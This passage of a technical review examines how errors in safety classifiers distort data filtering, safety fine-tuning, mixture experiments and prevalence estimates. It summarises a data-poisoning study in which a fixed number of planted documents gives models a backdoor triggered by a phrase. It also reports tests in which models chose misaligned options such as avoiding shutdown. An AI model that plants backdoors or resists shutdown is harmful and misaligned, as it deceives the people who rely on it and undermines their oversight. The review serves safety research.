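SGTM removed the most biology. An unfiltered model could match its biology performance with 1% of the computation, compared with 4% or 5% for the filters. SGTM also did much less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, though more than the weak one. The filters have negative penalties for general knowledge because the researchers kept the length of training fixed, so the filtered models trained on other articles in place of the removed biology.

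SGTM left the model with less knowledge of biology than strict filtering did, but this gave no lasting advantage against someone determined to restore that knowledge. When the researchers trained the models further on biology, those trained with SGTM and with the strict filter each took 350 steps to reach the unfiltered model's level, and the one trained with the weak filter took 325. A model treated with RMU, which removes knowledge after training, took only 50.

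Nobody measured the topic classifier's errors on these articles, so the experiment can't show how much effect a given error rate has. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, using a related method. The model in that experiment has a small removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text labelled with a subject always updates that subject's module, and unlabelled text updates everything. The text on all four subjects together was 1% of the size of the rest of the corpus, which is closer to how rare hazardous text is than the share of Spanish stories was.

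In one test with an 800-million-parameter model, Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data. Ordinary filtering treats unlabelled text as harmless, so it acted like a filter with 50% sensitivity and no false flags. It removed half of the target text, but the filtered model still performed as well on the removed subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training. With the modules, the figure was 60%. The share of text removed can therefore be a poor guide to the share of knowledge removed.

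### Training against flagged text

Glarou and Jaggi added suppression to filtering, training the model to do worse on the most medical of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model's medical loss down to that of an unfiltered model.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | With suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
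| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio grew with model size, even though the largest model had a gentler setting. An attacker would still need very little text in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens in the bottom row are about 0.01% of the model's training data. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the nearest subject that was meant to be kept.

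Both uses of the flag depend on the same ranking of the documents, so a ranking error can affect both. If the classifier ranks a medical document too low, the document stays in the training data and out of the suppression set. Suppression can then offset what the model learns from that document only if its effects spread beyond the suppression set. They do spread to some extent, as the suppressed models also got worse at predicting medical papers and exam answers from other sources. If the classifier ranks a harmless document too high, the filter removes it from the training data, and suppression may also train the model against it.

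Glarou and Jaggi describe both effects but didn't vary the classifier's quality, so the size of either is unknown. Their closest evidence comes from the smallest model, where suppression made medical knowledge harder to restore even when they had removed nothing from the training data. That suggests suppression could partly compensate for missed documents. But the classifier had correctly identified many of the documents left in for that test, unlike the documents it would actually miss.

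They also used the classifier to choose some of the evaluation text, so a medical document that it missed would count as general text. Their measurements on medical papers and exam questions from other sources don't have this problem.

### Do larger models need better filters?

Rathi and Radford found that filtering slowed medical learning more in larger models. Roland and colleagues found the same pattern in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They used accurate labels and did a single run at each of the two largest sizes. They suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger models also learn facts found only in the removed text.

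An experiment on sabotage seems to point the other way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on corpora that included documents designed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour (here, producing gibberish) that appears only after a trigger phrase. About the same small number of poisoned documents was enough for all the models, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

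*Beyond Data Filtering* infers from this that larger models need increasingly accurate classifiers. At a given sensitivity and prevalence, the number of missed documents grows in proportion to the size of the corpus. If a fixed number of missed documents were enough to teach a model something dangerous, a corpus 20 times as large would require one-twentieth the miss rate, so a developer would need 99.5% sensitivity where 90% had been adequate.

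The two findings are compatible because the slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. Suppose a filter slows learning by a factor of 10 in a small model and 100 in a model trained with 1,000 times the computation. By this measure, filtering is ten times as effective in the large model, but the large model still knows more about the subject. The small filtered model knows as much as an unfiltered model trained with a tenth of the small model's computation, while the large one knows as much as an unfiltered model trained with 10 times the small model's computation, a 100-fold difference. A filtered model's knowledge stays constant only if the slowdown grows as fast as the computation does. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models still improve at medicine as they grow, but more slowly.

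It is also doubtful how far poisoning results apply to documents that a filter misses by accident. An attacker writes every document to teach the same thing, while missed documents may cover hundreds of topics. The gibberish experiment also taught a very simple behaviour, whereas carrying out a dangerous procedure requires many facts and some judgement. The experiment's trigger hardly appears in clean text, so extra clean text does little to contradict what the model learned. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the experiment, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours, which earlier attackers had found harder to plant.

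Accidental misses could be worse than deliberately poisoned documents in other respects. They are not a random sample, and if a classifier consistently overlooks one kind of document, the model may see many documents that teach the same thing. Ordinary scientific text also covers much of what a hazardous document assumes, so a large model might need only a few hazardous documents to learn the rest. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering stops working at some larger model size, because capable models might learn from the few examples that slip through or from text that a user supplies.

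The evidence about accidental errors comes from models smaller than those where such errors matter. Rathi and Radford's tests with flipped labels stopped at 521 million parameters, and the test in which Roland and colleagues left out half the labels used 800 million. The favourable trend up to 5 billion parameters assumes that the labels are right.

### Can a filter remove too much?

False flags do harm beyond the loss of general knowledge if a model needs to have seen harmful text to recognise and refuse it. Rathi and Radford cite two studies that support this worry, a 2025 study by Li and colleagues and an older one by Longpre and colleagues. Both found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at telling whether new text was toxic and could be harder to get to refuse correctly.

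Rathi and Radford got a different result with medicine. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of each.

- The model trained without medical tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.
- A model that could see medical tokens but not learn to predict them refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one.
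- The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it had largely failed to learn the distinction.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a model only has to detect unfamiliar words to refuse medical questions. Toxicity is harder because toxic and harmless sentences share many words, so the model has to distinguish them by how those words are used. In a further test that fits this explanation, filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar.

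If this is right, the danger of removing too much data depends on what the developer wants the model to refuse. A model trained on almost nothing about a subject can still refuse every question about it. But if the developer wants the model to explain how a vaccine works and not how to make a virus more dangerous, the model has to distinguish between two topics in the same field. A filter that wrongly removes harmless discussion of viruses would make that harder.

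The failure of document filtering is also a concern because most published safety filters work on documents. A possible reason for the failure is that documents that pass such a filter can still contain scattered medical sentences, which may blur the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text. The test covered only one subject and one model size.

### Mislabelled examples in safety fine-tuning

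Labels also matter after pretraining, when developers fine-tune a model on a smaller set of examples to shape its behaviour. A single example may teach the model both something useful and something harmful, as when an answer uses correct financial terminology to give bad financial advice.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to teach a model only the wanted behaviour when some training examples also show unwanted behaviour. The method sorts the examples into clean ones, which show only the wanted behaviour, and mixed ones, which show both. Each mixed example comes with an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model learns to produce it only on request. The clean examples come with varied instructions that don't ask for it, and they are oversampled during training.

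The researchers then introduced sorting errors in six experiments with models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Treating mixed examples as clean substantially increased the unwanted behaviour when nobody had asked for it, while the reverse error had comparatively little effect.

The method accounts for some of this asymmetry. Clean examples made up 5% of the data but 25% of what the model saw during training, so a mixed example mislabelled as clean had five times its natural weight. Such an example also taught the model to misbehave under ordinary instructions, which the method is meant to prevent. A clean example mislabelled as mixed only teaches the model that it can behave well even when asked not to. Dymkiewicz and colleagues made use of this by replacing up to half of the mixed answers with clean ones, which made the model less likely to misbehave on request.

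When labels are comparisons, a wrong label can counteract a correct one. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common fine-tuning method, the developer shows the model pairs of answers and marks the better one in each. Reversing a mark teaches the model to prefer the worse answer. If 40% of the marks are reversed at random, the correct pairs outnumber the reversed ones by only 20% of the total.

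*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) reports a test in which up to 40% of the preference labels were reversed. DPO's performance fell markedly as more labels were reversed. Methods designed to tolerate bad labels declined less, and the best results came from a method that also used scores from a separate model. The reversals didn't affect those scores, an advantage the method might not have in practice. A separate model that had learned from the same kind of labels, or shared the blind spots of the people or programs that produced them, would tend to make errors on the same pairs.

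## How do filter errors mislead experiments that compare mixtures?

Researchers test how a kind of text affects a model by training several models on mixtures with different shares of it and comparing their behavior. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of ordinary web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The models wrote more toxic text as the share rose. But when the team adjusted the models' internal activations to suppress toxicity, models that had seen some 4chan text became less toxic than models that had seen none. Li and colleagues think that exposure gives a model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which is easier to suppress.

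Conclusions like these depend on knowing the share. Researchers who use a filter to measure the share in existing corpora tend to overstate the share's effect, while those who use the filter's labels to build the mixtures tend to understate it.

### Measuring the share with a filter

Suppose a filter has the same error rates on every corpus. The share of documents it flags then follows the formula that gave the share of people a questionnaire counts as exposed:

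observed share = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share

As before, the first term cancels when researchers compare two corpora, and the running example's filter multiplies the true difference between their shares by 0.85. The models still learned from the full difference, so dividing the change in behaviour by the observed change in share overstates a linear effect by a factor of 1/0.85, or about 1.18. If sensitivity were 60%, the filter would multiply the difference by 0.55, and the estimate would be about 1.82 times the true effect.

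In the table below, a model trained on no target text gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each percentage point of target text in the mixture raises that rate by two percentage points.

| True share | Observed at 90% sensitivity | Observed at 60% sensitivity | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.85% | 5.55% | 12% |
| 5% | 9.25% | 7.75% | 20% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 10.5% | 30% |
| Estimated effect per point | 2.35 | 3.64 | true effect: 2 |

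These errors can't create an effect where none exists, and they leave the correlation between share and behaviour unchanged. A researcher who measures a new corpus with the same filter will also predict its effect correctly, because the same distortion applies to both measurements. The results mislead when the researcher treats the observed share as the true one. A corpus with no target text would have an observed share of 5%, and its model would still give harmful answers 10% of the time. But extending the line in the 90% column down to an observed share of zero gives a harmful-answer rate of −1.8%, which might wrongly suggest that removing the target text would eliminate the behaviour.

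Epidemiologists know this bias from ecologic studies, which compare groups such as towns using the share of people exposed in each. *Effects of Nondifferential Exposure Misclassification in Ecologic Studies* (Brenner, Savitz and colleagues, 1992) showed that nondifferential errors make such studies overestimate the association between exposure and disease, sometimes extremely. In studies of individuals, these errors usually lead to underestimates.

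An example from *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* shows why the two kinds of study are biased in opposite directions. In the example, exposure raises a person's risk of disease by 70 percentage points, from 10% to 80%. In one group 20% of members are exposed, and in the other 90% are. Exposure is measured with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

- **Comparing individuals:** The errors put unexposed people among those labelled exposed, and the reverse. The two labels then have more similar risks, 68% and 26%, and the difference shrinks to 42 points.
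- **Comparing groups:** The average risks, 24% and 73%, don't depend on anyone's label, so they stay correct. But the exposed shares appear to be 32% and 74%, so the same 49-point difference in risk seems to come from a 42-point difference in exposure. The estimated effect is 117 points, which is impossible for a risk.

Comparing mixtures in an experiment resembles comparing groups. Each model learns from its whole corpus, and its behaviour doesn't depend on how the filter labelled each document.

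Researchers can avoid part of the problem by averaging a continuous score over the corpus instead of counting documents above a threshold. According to *Effects of systematic exposure assessment errors in partially ecologic case-control studies* (2002), random errors in individual measurements hardly matter for a group's average if the sample is large, but systematic errors do. If a toxicity score is too high for some documents and too low for others, the errors cancel over millions of documents, but not if the score is consistently too high for one dialect.

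### Building mixtures from labelled text

Researchers more often set the share themselves, by adding flagged documents at a chosen rate. The earlier formula for the true share of such a mixture implies that, for any two mixtures,

true difference = (precision + negative predictive value − 1) × intended difference

In the running example, the factor is 0.154 + 0.999 − 1, or about 0.15. A researcher who intends to compare mixtures with 0% and 10% target text actually compares 0.11% with 1.63%. If each percentage point of target text adds two points to the rate of harmful answers, that rate rises from 10.2% to 13.3%, instead of by the 20 points the researcher would have expected. With 500 test questions per model, the standard error of the difference is about two points, so the researcher would probably report that the text has no clear effect. Measuring the smaller difference with the same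 relative precision would take roughly 40 times as many questions.

The same factor applies when researchers compare a filtered corpus with the original. The filter in the running example removes 5.85% of the documents but lowers the true share by only 0.89 points, or 15% of the percentage removed.

Filter errors affect how to interpret an experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*, which tested whether text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly. The researchers gave each model scenarios with an aligned and a misaligned option, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The model trained on the original corpus chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, while the model trained without the 9.30% of documents that a keyword filter had flagged chose it 31% of the time. The filter presumably flagged some of those documents by mistake, so the share of text about AI would have fallen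 by less than 9.30 points, and its effect per point would be larger than the raw figures suggest. However, the wrongly flagged documents are not a random sample of the corpus, and removing them could also have changed the model's behaviour.

Researchers can also set a share without relying on a classifier. The same researchers used language models to write synthetic documents in which an AI behaves well or badly, and added them at about 1% of the training data. The true share is then close to the intended one, unless the language models often failed to follow their instructions.

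Li and colleagues used the source as the label, treating 4chan as almost completely toxic and the C4 web corpus as almost completely clean. If only 60% of 4chan text and 0.5% of C4 were toxic, each additional percentage point of 4chan text in the mixture would raise the toxic share by about 0.6 points. A mixture with 10% 4chan text would then be 6.5% toxic, so researchers looking for the most useful amount of toxic text would overestimate it. 4chan also has its own slang and format, which could cause effects that researchers attribute to toxicity. And because the researchers kept the amount of C4 text fixed, models trained on more 4chan text also trained on more text overall.

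False positives can also distort a comparison between training methods. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) sorts Reddit text by score into "not toxic", "possibly toxic" and "definitely toxic", then trains a model to understand toxic text without producing it. One version does not train the model to predict the toxic text, while another penalises the model for predicting it. False positives harm the second version more, because it then penalises the model for predicting normal text. In a comparison that used a poor classifier, the second version could look like the worse method because of labelling errors.

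### When error rates differ between corpora

The overstatement of 1.18 assumes that the filter is equally accurate on every corpus. If it isn't, the bias can go in any direction.

Suppose corpus A, made up of general web pages, has a true share of target documents of 5%, and corpus B, made up of forum pages, has a true share of 1%. The filter catches 90% of target documents in both, but its specificity is 95% on A and 90% on B, so it flags 9.25% of A and 10.8% of B. With the effect from the earlier table, the model trained on A gives harmful answers 20% of the time and the model trained on B 12%. Because the filter flags more of B and the model trained on B gives fewer harmful answers, a researcher could conclude that the target text improves behaviour.

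Because nearly all documents are harmless, a one-point drop in the filter's specificity on one corpus raises that corpus's observed share of harmful documents by almost a full point. If the true shares in two corpora differ by less than that, the observed difference may mostly reflect what kind of harmless text each corpus contains.

Corpora can also differ in ways that affect behaviour directly, and comparing groups magnifies the resulting bias. In another example from *Bias magnification in ecologic studies*, exposure raises risk by 20 points in each of two groups. In the first group, 40% of people are exposed. In the second, 60% are exposed and the background risk is 40 points higher. Pooling the individuals and ignoring the groups gives an estimated effect of 28 points, which is somewhat too high. Comparing the group averages gives 220 points, because it attributes the whole 40-point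 difference in background risk to a 20-point difference in exposure.

A researcher who compares models that different companies trained on similar-looking corpora faces the same risk. To estimate the effect of one type of data, the researcher divides the difference in the models' behaviour by the difference in that data's share of each corpus. When the difference in share is small, the division magnifies any difference in behaviour that comes from model size or later training. Filter errors usually magnify it further by making the difference in share look even smaller. Experiments that change one ingredient and keep the rest fixed largely avoid this problem.

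### When the filter and the evaluation share errors

Researchers often use a second classifier, or judge, to decide which of a model's answers are harmful. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's and equally common for all models, the observed difference in behaviour is the true difference multiplied by the judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1. If the judge were as accurate as the filter in the running example, this reduction would exactly offset the overstatement from using a measured share. If the researcher had instead set the share by label, the two errors would compound, and the estimated effect would be only 13% of the real one.

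When the filter and the evaluation share errors, filtering usually looks more effective than it is. This can happen when researchers build both from the same material, as O'Brien and colleagues did with the WMDP questions. Suppose half of the hazardous text in a corpus concerns subjects on the test, and the filter catches 98% of that half but only 50% of the other. Then 26% of the hazardous text remains in the corpus, but the test covers only the subjects for which 2% remains.

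*Alignment Pretraining* reduces this risk by holding some questions back. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one set of questions from articles and similar sources, and another from textbook chapters. The researchers generated thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations for each article question, but none for the textbook questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

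| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered corpus | 31% | 22% |
| Original plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Original plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The article questions alone would have suggested that a small amount of misaligned data made the model generally worse. The held-out textbook questions show no such effect, so the model may have learned what to expect in the situations the article questions cover. The benefit of the aligned examples did carry over to the textbook questions. The two sets are not fully independent, though, because the same model wrote both and they cover related risks.

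A related problem arises when the same family of models labels the training data and judges the answers. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful, 6% through open abuse and 4% through coded insults that the labelling model doesn't recognise. Filtering with that model's labels removes openly abusive text but not coded insults, so a model trained on the filtered data gives 1% openly abusive answers and still gives 4% coded ones. Harmful answers fall by half, from 10% to 5%. A judge that also misses coded insults would report a fall from 6% to 1%, or 83%. A judge that instead missed 40% of harmful answers at random would report a fall from 6% to 3%, which is the correct 50%.

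When the labelling model and the judge share false positives, an experiment can show an effect that isn't real. If the labelling model mistakes a dialect for abuse, filtering removes harmless text in that dialect, and the trained model writes in it less often. A judge from the same family as the labelling model then finds less abuse in the trained model's answers, even though the model is no less abusive than one trained on unfiltered data. If researchers add flagged text instead of removing it, the same mistake makes harmless text in the dialect appear to teach abuse.

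The bias reverses if the evaluation concentrates on what the filter misses. A test made entirely of coded insults would show no benefit from the filter above, even though harmful answers fell by half. Such a test is useful for finding weaknesses, but it can't measure the overall effect.

*Work-life conflict and associations with work- and nonwork-related factors*, which takes both exposure and outcome from one Swiss survey, acknowledges that using separate sources would have strongly reduced the risk of dependent errors. For a mixture experiment, this suggests evaluating the trained models with human judges or with a judge from a different model family than the filter's, although two families trained on similar text could still make some of the same errors.

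### Regressions on machine-made labels

Researchers also use labels to study individual documents or answers, for example to test whether toxic comments receive more approval or whether hazardous pages tend to be well written. They often use regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one variable while holding others fixed. Because these studies analyze individual items, random errors in a two-class label usually shrink its estimated effect, but errors related to other variables can distort the estimate much more.

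TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, tested this in four sets of simulations, each treating a classifier's labels as correct.

| What the classifier labels | Its errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A possible cause | Unrelated to the outcome | 72% | Too close to zero |
| A possible cause | Related to the outcome | 74% | Wrong sign |
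| The outcome | Unrelated to the causes | 72% | Biased |
| The outcome | Related to a cause | 73% | Severely biased |

The classifier in the second row was slightly more accurate than the one in the first, but its labels led to a much worse estimate. It made fewer false positives and more false negatives as the outcome rose, so items with high outcomes tended to be labeled "no", and this outweighed the real effect. A correlation of only −0.17 between the errors and the part of the outcome that the true variables left unexplained was enough to do this here, where those variables explained just 10% of the outcome's variation.

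If a safety filter missed hazardous content more often in well-written documents, researchers who relied on its labels could conclude that hazardous documents are badly written even if the opposite were true.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues found a milder case in real data. The Perspective toxicity classifier matched human labels on 92% of 448,000 comments from news sites, but it was more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. In a regression on the classifier's labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, but there was no detectable relationship when the same regression used human labels. They also reviewed 48 studies that used text classifiers. While 85% published accuracy measures such as precision or recall, only one corrected its results for the errors.

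Even very accurate classifiers can cause this problem in large datasets. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations with 25,000 observations, a true effect of 2 and labels that were wrong 1.2% of the time. Errors of that size lower the estimate only to about 1.95, but with so much data the margin of error is roughly 0.03. The 95% confidence intervals had the right width but were centred too low, so they contained the true effect in about 5% of simulations instead of 95%.

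*Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron, 2026) found that even lower error rates can have this effect. In one simulation with 8,000 observations, false positives and false negatives each made up less than 0.6% of the data, and the uncorrected intervals contained the true value 15.5% of the time. The bias was twice as large when 5% of the items belonged to the class rather than 50%.

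The job advertisements that both groups of researchers studied show the importance of rarity most clearly. A language model labelled each advertisement by whether it offered remote work. In a test on 4,050 advertisements, 1.0% were false positives and 0.8% were false negatives. Battaglia and colleagues estimated the pay premium for remote jobs within each occupation, and correcting for these errors raised the average size of the estimate from 0.226 to 0.337 on a logarithmic scale.

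In the test set, the labels had a precision of 96.6% and a negative predictive value of 98.8%. Regressing on a two-class label multiplies the effect by precision + negative predictive value − 1, the same factor that applies to a share set by label. At the test-set rates, this would remove less than 5% of the effect, so an increase of almost half seems far too large. But 28% of the test advertisements offered remote work, which is much rarer in many occupations, and precision would probably be lower there.

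In hotels and restaurants in San Diego, the classifier marked only 2.4% of advertisements as remote. If false positives made up 0.9% of all advertisements there, as Christensen and colleagues assumed, more than a third of those marks were wrong. Correction raised their estimate from 0.649 to 0.897, which increased the estimated pay premium for remote jobs from 91% to about 145%. Their correction is an approximation for small errors. Dividing 0.649 by the shrinkage factor, 0.62 at their assumed error rates, would give about 1.05.

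Safety filters are usually less accurate than this classifier and target content that is at least as rare, so a regression on their labels can underestimate a real effect by even more.

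## How can a validation subsample correct the estimates?

Developers can correct for a filter's errors without relabelling the whole corpus. They draw a sample from the filtered corpus by a known design, called a validation subsample, and label it with the reference standard. A few thousand careful labels can improve an estimate for millions of documents, such as the share that are targets. How much the estimate improves depends on which documents developers label, how rare the targets are, and how good the careful labels are. The calculations below assume at first that the reference standard is always right.

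### Which documents to label

In a simple random sample, every document in the corpus is equally likely to be selected, so the sample can estimate all of the filter's error measures directly. But rare documents are also rare in the sample. A random sample of 2,500 documents from the running example would contain about 25 target documents, and the filter would have missed only two or three of them.

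In a stratified sample, the developer divides the corpus by filter label or score and chooses how many documents to draw from each part, or stratum. The developer can find more targets by drawing heavily from the flagged documents, but must then weight the results to correct for the imbalance. If the sample includes 500 of the 58,500 flagged documents and 2,000 of the 941,500 unflagged ones, each sampled flagged document represents 117 documents and each sampled unflagged one about 471.

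An external sample comes from another corpus, such as a published test set. The sensitivity and specificity measured on it are useful only if the filter is equally accurate on both corpora, which is a strong assumption. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword blocklist had a specificity of about 31% on its test set but about 92% on the training corpus.

| Documents labelled | Precision | Sensitivity and specificity | Prevalence |
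|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sample stratified by filter label | Yes | After weighting | After weighting |
| External sample | Only if prevalence also matches | Only if accuracy matches | Only if accuracy matches |
| Flagged documents only | Yes | No | Lower limit only |

Labelling only flagged documents, as in the audit of the SafeLM classifier, can't be used to estimate the filter's sensitivity, because the sample contains none of the targets the filter missed.

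Sometimes researchers can't control who or what enters the validation sample. In *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample*, Shen, Isenberg and colleagues (2025) worked with a dementia study in which only an autopsy could confirm Alzheimer's disease, and only some participants had agreed to one. They estimated each person's probability of being in the autopsied group and gave more weight to people who had been unlikely to be in it. This works only if the model of selection is right, everyone had some chance of selection, and selection doesn't depend on the disease after accounting for the other variables in the model. A developer who checked only documents that users had complained about would have the same problem, whereas one who drew the sample would already know the selection probabilities.

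### Two ways to correct the prevalence

The earlier formula for the observed share gives the share of documents that a filter flags at a given prevalence. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen solved it for prevalence, to correct the results of medical screening tests:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, this gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or 1.0%. The numerator is the share of flagged documents minus the false positive rate, and dividing by 0.85 scales up the difference.

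The predictive-value estimator starts from the labels instead. The developer estimates the target share among flagged documents and among unflagged ones, then weights each by the size of its stratum:

prevalence = precision × share flagged + (1 − negative predictive value) × share unflagged

This also gives 1.0%, from 0.154 × 0.0585 + 0.00106 × 0.9415.

Of the two methods, only the Rogan–Gladen formula can use an external sample with a different prevalence, but it can fail badly if the error rates are wrong. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the training corpus. With the sensitivity and specificity from the blocklist's test set, the formula gives a prevalence of about −209%. A developer would notice that this is impossible, but a smaller error could produce a plausible number. In the running example, estimating the specificity at 94.5% instead of 95% would give a prevalence of 0.4%.

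### Which correction is more precise?

Suppose the developer labels a simple random sample of 2,500 documents from the running example and knows the share of flagged documents in the whole corpus. The standard error of the estimated prevalence depends on the method.

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Counting the targets in the sample and ignoring the filter | 0.20 |
| Predictive-value estimator | 0.19 |
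| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates as measured in the sample | 0.52 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction is much worse than ignoring the filter. The sample measures the filter's 95% specificity with a standard error of 0.44 points. That error carries over to the prevalence estimate, where it is large relative to a prevalence of 1%, and dividing by 0.85 makes it larger. The predictive-value estimator avoids this problem but barely improves on a simple count, because most flags are wrong and therefore do little to identify the targets.

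Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that when the labelled documents are a random sample and there are two classes, the predictive-value approach has the smallest variance that any standard method can achieve in large samples. The Rogan–Gladen variance, by contrast, contains the factor 1/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)², so the variance grows quickly as the classifier gets worse. In their simulations with 60% sensitivity and specificity, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the best ones.

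Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when a Rogan–Gladen correction beats using the same number of careful labels on their own. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q and machine labels cost nothing, the condition is

prevalence × (1 − prevalence) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

A q of about 85% is enough when half of all items belong to the class, but q has to be about 99% when only 1% do.

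They also show that the balance of classes among the labelled items affects the width of the interval. By their variance formula, an external sample of 1,250 targets and 1,250 harmless documents would estimate prevalence in the running example with a standard error of 0.72 percentage points, compared with 0.52 for a sample of the same size that is 99% harmless. The balanced sample would measure sensitivity far more precisely, so the best mix depends on whether the developer needs to estimate prevalence or sensitivity.

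### When the corpus changes after validation

Developers may want to reuse old validation results on a new web crawl. The table applies the running example's results, unchanged, to a corpus that differs from the original in one way.

| Change in the new corpus | True prevalence | Rogan–Gladen | Predictive-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Prevalence rises to 3% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
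| Specificity falls to 94% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

If only prevalence changes, the Rogan–Gladen estimate stays correct, but the predictive-value estimate misses 87% of the change because it still uses the old precision. If specificity falls by one percentage point, the Rogan–Gladen estimate more than doubles.

Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, studied this choice for statistics offices, which might use a classifier to count houses with solar panels from aerial photographs. They proved that if an office labels a test set once and reuses it every quarter while the prevalence changes, the predictive-value estimator is biased toward the old prevalence, and a larger test set doesn't reduce this bias. The Rogan–Gladen estimator's bias shrinks as the test set grows, so the better estimator depends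 on the test set's size, the classifier's accuracy and the prevalence.

Their argument assumes that the true class produces the features the classifier uses, as a solar panel produces certain pixels, and that this relationship stays the same. Lee and colleagues make a similar assumption when they recommend Rogan–Gladen for language-model judges because the judge and its instructions stay fixed while the mix of answers changes. The assumption is less plausible for filters, because a new crawl can bring in different kinds of harmless text as well as more or less harmful text. Labeling a small new sample from each corpus is therefore safer than relying on either correction with old results.

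### A stratified example

Suppose the developer labels 500 flagged documents and finds 77 targets, then labels 2,000 unflagged documents and finds 2. The predictive-value estimate is

0.0585 × 77/500 + 0.9415 × 2/2,000 = 0.90% + 0.09% = 1.0%

The standard error is the square root of the sum, over strata, of (share of corpus)² × t(1 − t)/n, where t is the target share in the stratum's sample and n is the number of documents labelled from that stratum. Here it is 0.12 percentage points. Simple random sampling would give a standard error of 0.20 points with 2,500 documents and would require about 7,400 to match the stratified sample.

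The same sample gives a much less precise estimate of sensitivity. After weighting, the 77 flagged targets represent about 9,010 documents and the 2 missed ones represent about 940, so sensitivity is estimated at 90.5%. (Without weighting, the estimate would be 77/79, or 97%.) But the 2 missed targets were found among only 2,000 unflagged documents, and the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.012% to 0.36%. The filter could therefore have missed between 110 and 3,400 targets, which puts its sensitivity anywhere from about 73% to 99%. One more missed document in the sample would have lowered the estimate to 86%.

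Labelling more flagged documents would hardly reduce the uncertainty, since almost all of it comes from the documents the filter missed. The relative error in the estimated number of missed documents is roughly one divided by the square root of how many the developer finds. To reduce that error to 20%, the developer would need to find about 25 missed documents, which means labelling about 23,500 unflagged ones, or 390 hours of work at one minute each.

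Missed targets are even harder to estimate when the content is rarer. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 2,000 unflagged documents would contain no missed targets about 80% of the time. When a sample contains none, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on their share of unflagged documents at 3/n, here 0.15%, which would allow for about 1,400 missed targets per million documents. The filter flags 900 targets per million at that prevalence, so its sensitivity could still be as low as 39%.

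Stratifying the unflagged documents by score can reduce the labelling needed, because the targets a filter misses often score just below its threshold. Suppose 41,500 of the unflagged documents in the running example score close to the threshold and contain 800 of the 1,000 missed targets, while the other 900,000 contain 200. Labelling 1,000 random documents from each group estimates the number of missed targets with a standard error of about 460, compared with about 690 for labelling 2,000 drawn at random from all the unflagged documents.

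The remaining error comes almost entirely from the low-scoring group. Most samples of 1,000 from it would contain no targets, so the developer would estimate 800 missed targets with a standard error that is much too small. This design therefore works best when the filter rarely gives targets very low scores. A lecture that explains a dangerous method without technical vocabulary could score near zero, and a developer who labelled only documents close to the threshold would never find it.

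### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a related correction, prediction-powered inference (PPI), in 2023. It takes the estimate from machine labels for the whole corpus and subtracts the average error of those labels in a random validation sample. In the running example, the filter flags 5.85% of documents, and a typical sample would show that this is 4.85 percentage points too high, which leaves a corrected estimate of 1.0%. The developer doesn't need to estimate sensitivity or specificity.

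A refinement called PPI++ lets the developer decide how much to rely on the machine labels:

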